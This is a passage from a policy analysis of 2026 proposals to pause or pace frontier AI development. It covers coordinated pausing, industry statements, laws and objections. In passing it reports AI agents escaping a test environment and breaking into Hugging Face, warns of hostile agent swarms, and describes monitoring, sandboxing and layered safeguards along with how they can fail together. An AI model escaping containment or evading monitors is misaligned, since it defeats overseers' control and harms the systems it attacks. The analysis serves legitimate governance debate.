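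They still see drawbacks to Anthropic's change. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same effect if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable but defends the release. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some may use its change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return.

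The appeal to honesty is also awkward because many people took Anthropic's old promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. Readers now have to trust new commitments from the same company, which sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the new policy in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. In his October 2026 reply, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He said this works far better for a company at the frontier.

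That premise is crucial because if a company could do as much good from second place, losing first place would be a poor reason to release a risky model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that it can, and that by staying at the frontier Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

Anthropic has delayed models without a binding promise to do so. Amodei says it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but restricted them to selected partners until June, when it had stronger protections against cyber misuse, and that this probably lost it much of a several-month lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks that spring, so Anthropic kept its restrictions for a while even after a rival had shown similar ability. Amodei gave this account in defence of his company, but it counts against the idea that a developer will always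 lower its standards once a rival catches up.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, though Amodei said no particular safety problem had prompted the training delay. In Epoch's August figures, Anthropic led OpenAI by about 20 days of progress. If the gap was still that small, Anthropic could lose first place because of the six-week delay, but it would be unlikely to fall behind developers that were four to six months back.

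## The view that a shared loss makes joint restraint possible

Some people think that leading developers who have all lost the same inability argument could hold back together, so that none would fall behind the others. The pessimistic argument starts from the same close race, but it depends on the assumption that a developer that stops will stop alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

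### Why stopping together could be easier

By Epoch AI's August figures, if Anthropic had stopped alone for three months, OpenAI would have passed it, and Google DeepMind, which was four and a half months behind, would have closed two-thirds of the gap. If all three had stopped, the gaps between them would have stayed about the same. Each would have lost some income from new models, without losing customers to a better model from the other two.

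The effect of joint restraint depends largely on what the companies stop. If they only hold back releases, a company that is behind can keep training and catch up in private. If they stop training but not research, the company with the best ideas may gain. Companies outside the agreement also keep going. Amodei accepts this last limit. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If Chinese developers trail by Epoch's average of 7 months, a complete stop by US companies would erase the lead in 7 months, and working at half speed would erase it in 14.

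A shared loss of the inability argument also means that no developer can justify carrying on by saying its models are too weak to be dangerous, as rivals truthfully can when only one company's model becomes dangerous. But a company could still claim that its safeguards are better than everyone else's, and it might be right. If it made a convincing argument for them, it would be a safe exception.

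If the developers lost their safety arguments because their tests stopped being informative, they need much the same evidence. A joint hold would give a study like Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory trial time to finish while its results still applied to the newest models. Several companies could use the findings if their models were similar enough.

Amodei thinks time has become more valuable in general. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

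None of this helps if each company would rather race while the others wait. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that many wouldn't. A developer that would race if its rivals did may prefer to wait if they wait, because a catastrophe would hurt it too. He adds that assuming the others will cheat can be self-fulfilling. He concedes that a developer that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless, and a shared loss won't change its mind unless the evidence is good.

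### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how a joint stop might operate in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a GovAI paper. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of evaluations, meaning that it shows a dangerous capability, its developer pauses certain research and development. It does this every time a model fails.
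3. Other developers hear of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Step 3 is the most demanding for a company because it has to stop on account of another company's model. Suppose developer A finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks. B and C are training similar models that have not failed any test, but under the scheme they would have to stop too. A simultaneous loss makes this easier to accept, since B's and C's models also show the capability. Step 5 is no easier, because each company still has to show that its own precautions work, and the companies may be ready at different times.

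The scheme works better when the trigger is a real gain in capability than when it is uninformative tests. If Anthropic's quick biology tests were the trigger, for example, developers would have to pause on evidence that many of them would reasonably dispute. But if they wait for better tests, they may never pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure makes companies do it. The public can't press a company over a result it doesn't know about, so a developer has a reason to keep quiet about a failed evaluation or to test less thoroughly.

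In the second version, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause. This gives each developer some assurance that the others will pause too, but they have to believe one another's test results. An agreement between competitors to stop work may also break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett single out as an obstacle.

In the third, one auditor tests every participant's models, and all the participants pause if any model fails. Companies can no longer choose convenient tests, but they all depend on one auditor. If its tests miss a danger in one model, they will probably miss it in the others.

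The fourth version makes evaluation and pausing a legal duty, and it is the only version that binds developers that don't want to take part. It has the usual weaknesses of regulation in a fast-moving field. Legislators may act too late, tests written into rules go out of date, and the duty applies only within the jurisdiction that imposes it.

### What developers proposed in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). The idea gained support in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying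 afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

On 28 July, employees of rival developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

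As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories called for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior people at competing companies share a worry. It is much weaker evidence that their companies would give anything up, because signing it required no sacrifice from those companies.

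Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: since about the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents would try to do. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
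- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest.

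His rivals answered within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would adopt the first step too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they had only wanted favourable regulation. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to start addressing safety.

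The agreement was weaker than it appeared. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model limits misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents OpenAI was testing internally.

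On 22 November Pachocki made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and not to cross the first one until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One example of a sufficient advance was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. He expected AI to speed up alignment research, but probably not enough to keep pace with the training advances he thought possible as soon as 2027.

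On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and that the first test be whether people can monitor the model. They also wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something they cannot understand. Those limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

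Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. They said OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt it competitively. A shared rule is supposed to solve this problem. The pause also shows that OpenAI was willing to accept some competitive disadvantage before any such rule existed.

### A pause, a slower pace and a gate

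The proposals differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who decides | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Certain research and development, at the developer concerned and at others | A model shows dangerous capabilities in an evaluation | Developers, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version | Developers reach safety thresholds |
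| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The pace of automated AI development | Slowing down becomes necessary | Left to an international effort with US support | Left open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate at which capabilities grow | Capabilities outrun safety work | Companies in democracies with government support, then governments together | Safety work catches up, as outside evaluators confirm |
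| Pachocki at OpenAI, November 2026 | Development beyond a common limit | A model reaches the limit | Developers, through an industry standard | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Altman and Brockman at OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress beyond each threshold, and AI's lead over people | A model is about to pass a threshold | Developers through common standards; society on how far AI may exceed people | Developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards |

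Only Alaga and Schuett propose a coordinated pause in the strict sense, in which a finding at one company stops work at the others. Amodei proposes pacing, and says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training or technical progress. Under the two November proposals, each company stops when its own model reaches the threshold and resumes when it has met the condition. If several companies reached the threshold within a few weeks of one another, this would look much like a joint pause from outside, though they might resume months apart.

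A pause and a slowdown can lead to the same level of capability. At Epoch's rate of about 14 points a year, a six-month stop followed by six months at full speed adds about 7 points, and so does a year at half speed. A pause is easier to define, because either a company is doing the specified work or it isn't. With a slowdown, the companies have to agree on a measure of speed, but safety researchers get a series of slightly stronger models to study. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause after which the race resumes. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can meet.

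Pacing is mainly a way to keep future models from getting ahead of safety work, so it may not be enough when developers lose their safety arguments at the same time. If a developer already has a model that it can't show to be safe, training the next one more slowly doesn't make the current one any safer. The developer needs to withhold or restrict that model until it has a safeguards argument. Amodei's account of pacing, in which companies take adequate time to safeguard their models, could include such a delay, but pacing would then involve a stop for that model.

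### Objections to restraint by agreement

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and thinks Amodei is sincere, but he objects to letting the AI industry write its own rules. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also doubts that outside monitors achieve much without the threat of government penalties. As evidence of Anthropic's priorities, he points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's initial public offering.

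Anthropic's filing for that flotation gives Karpf some support. It states, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have insisted on that wording, since a company selling shares has to be careful about what it seems to promise. Even so, investors had no reason to expect a slowdown from the company whose chief executive was calling for one. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its own flotation because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do.

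Karpf's criticism is strongest against voluntary joint stops and weakest against legally required ones. Amodei himself considers regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. He and Karpf disagree largely about who writes the rules and who can punish a breach.

The American Conservative objects instead that pacing would create a cartel and that newcomers couldn't afford to comply with the rules. This is awkward for the hopeful view, because keeping their places is the very reason the leading companies would accept a common stop. The effect depends on the rule's design, though. A limit that applies only above a dangerous level of capability would let weaker companies keep catching up until they reached that level. Expensive reporting duties for every developer would do more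 to protect the leaders.

Carlsmith supports restraint on the whole but thinks its advocates should acknowledge its downsides. Delay postpones whatever benefits safe advanced AI would bring, and people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. He puts the background risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could achieve that for at least a few years. The figures are rough, and he is concerned with loss of control over superintelligence, so the calculation doesn't apply directly to a pause over cyberattacks. But it gives a reason to end a pause when further delay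 no longer improves safety much, instead of waiting for proof that AI is harmless.

He worries more that an international body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could be abused, particularly if it also controlled the most advanced systems, and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states that kept developing AI. He is less concerned about rules within one country, where a neutral regulator can approve models without building them and companies can keep competing. Between the US and China, an inspector who read a safety case might pass the secrets in it to the other side. That risk would make it hard for the two countries to agree on when either could resume.

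Better algorithms also limit how long a stop can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. This progress might slow during a pause, or AI systems might speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably maintain a stop for a few years, but that maintaining one for decades would be much harder.

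The most immediate weakness of the 2026 proposals is that nobody has set their essential terms. Pachocki gave no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

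A developer that has no intention of stopping can still endorse a limit if nobody has specified the number. Even so, it is reasonable to publish a principle before negotiating the numbers, and OpenAI did disclose sensitive data about its own models to start the discussion. Microsoft responded by publishing a comparable score for one of its models. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when the logarithm of perplexity fell to about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He did not propose that range as a limit, but if the companies set one just above it, they would find out fairly soon which of them were prepared to stop.

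## The view that governments must set the limit

A law can set the terms that the proposals of 2026 left open, including a penalty for any company that ignores the limit. Supporters of legislation think only a law can do this, because each developer has too much to gain from going ahead while the others wait.

### The case for a binding rule

Under a voluntary agreement, a company that holds back still risks losing customers, because any participant can leave and some developers may never join. A legal limit removes that risk if it covers every developer near the frontier and if breaking it would cost a company more than it could gain. The delay still costs the careful company money, but its rivals no longer profit from it. A legal duty to stop would also spare companies the antitrust trouble they might face if they agreed among themselves to stop.

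In many industries, customers can punish the maker of a dangerous product by buying a safer one. If one airline's planes are unsafe, passengers can fly with another, and a regulator can ground the planes without ending air travel. After a simultaneous loss, no leading developer can offer a model too weak to be dangerous. Customers could still pick the developer with the best safeguards, but many have little reason to, since the victims of misuse are mostly other people, such as the patients and staff of a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack.

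Victims can sue an AI company after it causes harm. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from liability, but that liability alone won't ensure safety. One reason is the size of the possible damage. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei has warned that a hostile swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter it from risking the largest disasters.

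The argument supports a conditional rule better than a flat ban, because a ban would also stop a developer that has a convincing safeguards argument and so has done what the public wanted.

### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. In June of that year, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

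Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

His November essay named five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The table compares the two sets of proposals. The details of the November essay come mainly from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is largely hostile to the plan.

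| Subject | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No assessment required | A risk assessment before each frontier training run |
| Testing | A government agency or authorised private bodies test for four dangers | The government or licensed outsiders test |
| Power to stop a model | The government can block or reverse a release | Testing comes with a power to block releases |
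| Evaluators inside the company | Not included | Required, on the model of bank supervision |
| Using a new model to build the next | A danger to test for, with no set limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency can extend |
| Incidents | Prompt reports in the four areas | Disclosure of serious incidents |

The June plan treated a model as a product that needs approval before it goes on sale. The November plan also covers what happens inside the company. That closes a large gap, because control over releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Amodei came to ask for a speed limit in only five months. In June he had thought that lawmakers shouldn't get ahead of the evidence, though stricter measures, suited to something like weapons-grade nuclear material, might be needed later.

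Amodei still does not propose a general power to halt training. As Freedom Bunker describes the plan, the government could block releases, but before training a developer would only have to complete an assessment. In Anthropic's voluntary version, the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer approves that assessment. A government that wanted to prevent a training run would need a further power, because an assessment is not a permit. Amodei continues to call a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

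The waiting period is the most specific part of the plan. A developer could not use a newly trained model to improve the capabilities of later ones until the period had passed. If a model could build its successor in 30 days without human help, a company could produce about 12 generations a year with no wait, four with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. The rule would slow companies most if self-improvement became fast. It would slow them relatively little today, because people and older models can continue the research during the wait.

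The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but of only 14 days. In the 30-day example, that would still allow about eight generations a year. Safety research is exempt, which leaves the company to decide what counts. Amodei wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as his company waits alone, and even a 60-day wait would have been about three times Anthropic's August lead over OpenAI. This is some evidence for the view that only a binding rule would work. However, he calls the 14-day rule experimental and says Anthropic may lengthen it, so competition may not be the only reason it is short.

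A law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof, and Amodei gives two answers in the June essay. In one passage he says the government should block a model that does not meet high safety standards. In his list of proposals, the government can block a model if it finds the risks unacceptable. Both rules would block a model that plainly has a dangerous ability and lacks good safeguards. They differ when the tests are uninformative, as Anthropic's quick biology tests have become. The developer then has to wait under the first rule until it can show that the model is safe, but can go ahead under the second because nobody can show that the model is dangerous. If several developers lost their inability arguments because their test results were ambiguous, the second rule might not stop any of them.

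### Congress, the White House and the British compact

Amodei's principles are an outline, and no bill yet contains them all. When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the framework's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The proposals in Congress vary widely. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have circulated the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which invites comments before anyone formally introduces a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill that goes well beyond Amodei's plan. It would immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that people cannot fully control. Amodei also supports three export-control bills (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security), which are meant to restrain China and would not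 limit American developers' models.

Congress has also argued for over a year about whether a federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. Supporters tried in 2025 to block state AI regulation without putting any federal rules in its place. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei opposed that attempt and wants a federal law to be a "floor rather than a ceiling". Thezvi agrees and would allow only very narrow preemption for frontier models. The dispute matters if developers lose their safety arguments at the same time, because a weak federal law that overrode the states could leave governments with less power than they have now.

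Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Lotz expects a shift in the balance of power in Washington and says calls for new restrictions are growing, so the next Congress may be more willing to act.

President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. His June executive order on AI introduced no mandatory testing, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It asks each company to do four things:

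- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore hire different auditors, apply different tests and both report success. None of the four commitments makes a release depend on an audit's result.

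The Accord's text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord has also had some effect. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, was glad of the agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he accepts that OpenAI's claim is plausible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised before the Accord existed.

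On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

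Burnham acted partly on advice from AISI, which believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. AISI also said that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

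The four guardrails set no capability limit and give nobody the power to order a halt. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Trump had already rejected the premise in September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Whether existing laws could stop several developers

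The European Union comes closest to having the power to set such a limit. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission could make the same request of several companies at once if it had grounds against each. But these measures apply only to the EU market, so a developer could keep training its models in the United States and selling them outside the EU.

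The laws in California, New York and Illinois are much weaker for this purpose. Amodei, whose company helped to pass all three, calls them transparency legislation. They mainly regulate disclosure, so a developer that publishes the required documents and reports its incidents can keep training and releasing models. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

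States might also struggle to go further. A writer in Lawfare argues that developers don't train a separate model for each state, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country. The US Constitution limits how far a state can apply its laws in other states. The Supreme Court upheld a California law that led pig farmers across the country to change their practices, but the writer thinks the facts of that case don't apply to AI. If courts agreed, a limit on training would need an act of Congress.

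### Objections

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known critic to accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was using fear to win rules that suited it and was damaging startups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that leading developers can afford large legal teams and would write the rules, then shut everyone else out.

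Amodei's thresholds partly answer this objection, since they would exempt a startup far below $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. The thresholds don't help a newcomer that grows large enough to challenge the leaders, because it would then have to pay for the tests and evaluators. The waiting period, though, could work against the leaders. Anthropic applies its own version only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, the leading company would have to wait while those behind it caught up, so an incumbent trying to protect itself would have little reason to propose the rule. The risk of capture is therefore a better reason to keep companies from writing the law than to have no law.

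Governments may also know too little to use these powers well. The US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the main requirements of one proposed federal framework rely on test methods, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to build. Amodei suggests that the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators instead of doing all the testing itself. AISI's cyber tests show that a public body can do useful technical work when it has the money. But better funding won't immediately produce a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and if developers have lost their safety arguments because no such test exists, the regulator won't be able to tell which models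 are safe either. It would then matter a great deal whether developers had to show that a model was safe or the regulator had to show that it was dangerous.

The objection that governments act too slowly is harder to answer. Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act and that early policy moves are at least a year behind the technology. If the G20 signs a compact in November 2027, about a year will have passed since Burnham proposed it. At Epoch's rate, the best models will have gained about 14 points by then, nearly twice the gap in August between Anthropic, in first place, and Meta, in sixth. Legislators can reduce the problem by granting a general power early and letting an agency adjust the details, as Amodei proposes for the length of the wait.

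Numbers written into the law itself would quickly become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years. It could then fall below Anthropic's proposed threshold without being any less capable.

Officials could also abuse the power to block a model. In his earlier essay, Amodei proposes confining the power to the four named dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Le Pogam is therefore unfair to that essay in complaining that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. But Amodei does not specify there what form the protection should take, and the details would matter because an official who blocks one company's model and approves its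 rival's can decide who leads the industry. Applying the same published test to every developer would leave less room for favouritism. Congress could also make the power expire after a few years unless it votes to renew it.

Finally, an American law would not bind Chinese developers. It would still cover every developer in Epoch's August comparison except Moonshot, since the others are American or belong to American companies. Amodei writes that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he thinks this lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, especially if export controls slow China down. A single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to half of that lead. An American law could therefore hold back all the leading US companies for a limited time, but a longer halt would depend on talks with China.

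## The view that no joint halt is needed

Some people think each company can deal with the danger on its own, so nobody has to negotiate a long halt with China. They generally accept that a company should stop when its own model is unsafe, but they deny that its rivals must stop too, even if none of them can make the inability argument any longer.

The best case for this view combines four claims. Safeguards can keep models safe even after they become capable of serious harm, a model that crosses a danger threshold may be less dangerous than that suggests, defenders need the newest models, and if only some developers slow down, the others gain an advantage. Few supporters rely on all four.

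### Who holds it, and for what reasons

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out a commercial version of this view on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, he pointed out, without asking anyone else to wait. He also wants a larger and more diverse set of independent evaluators (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

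The point about customers is good when the customer is the person who gets hurt, for example by an agent that deletes his files. But someone planning a cyberattack also wants an agent that does what he asks. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) accuses Zuckerberg of feeding extremism and addicting teenagers on his social networks throughout the 2010s. If that is right, demand for a product doesn't do much to make it safe. The Muse delay is evidence that a company will wait alone, but Meta was sixth in Epoch's August figures and had no lead to lose. A joint slowdown might also have kept it there.

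According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, wrote in November that AI could soon automate its own research, and that people would find a system 1,000 times smarter than themselves nearly impossible to control. Meta's remedy is to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of for self-improving AI. That is a weak limit for a growing company, because if its total computing power doubles and research keeps the same share, the computing power for research doubles too.

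Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, thinks that speed and safety are compatible. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Huang's advice that companies should pause if they find their products unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so Huang has an obvious financial interest in the question.

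President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown is China. He told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins," and argued that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no specifics. He has also said that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*) and has called the fears about AI "a hoax" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). These claims are separate, since a person could take the danger very seriously and still refuse to slow down because of China. The hoax claim is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

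Some researchers question only whether high test scores mean that a model is dangerous in practice. They can still support a halt, and so can people who are sceptical about AI in general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long disputed claims about AI progress, was alarmed by reports about Astra's design. In *Red Alert* (2026), he argued that the last thing anyone needs is a model that is harder to monitor.

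### Safeguards in place of inability

If every leading developer can show that its protective measures work, it doesn't matter much how many of them have lost the inability argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's several layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or raise an alarm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxing (isolating the model from other systems), and gives the model no live internet access. It relies more on alignment once staff and then customers can use the model, which must pass a safety review before each group gets access.

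Several layers protect well only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three layers stops 90 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If 1 per cent of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, about 11 in 1,000 get through.

OpenAI's leaders want common limits, so they don't advocate this view, but the company's actions support it because it has restricted its own work without a joint halt. In August 2026 it reported that many of its workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

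Whether safeguards are enough depends on the kind of harm. Developers can test protections against misuse fairly directly, by counting how often a red team gets past the filters and checking later models against the attacks that succeeded. OpenAI does this, and reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own results, but an outsider with enough access could repeat the tests. A patient attacker may still find something the testers missed.

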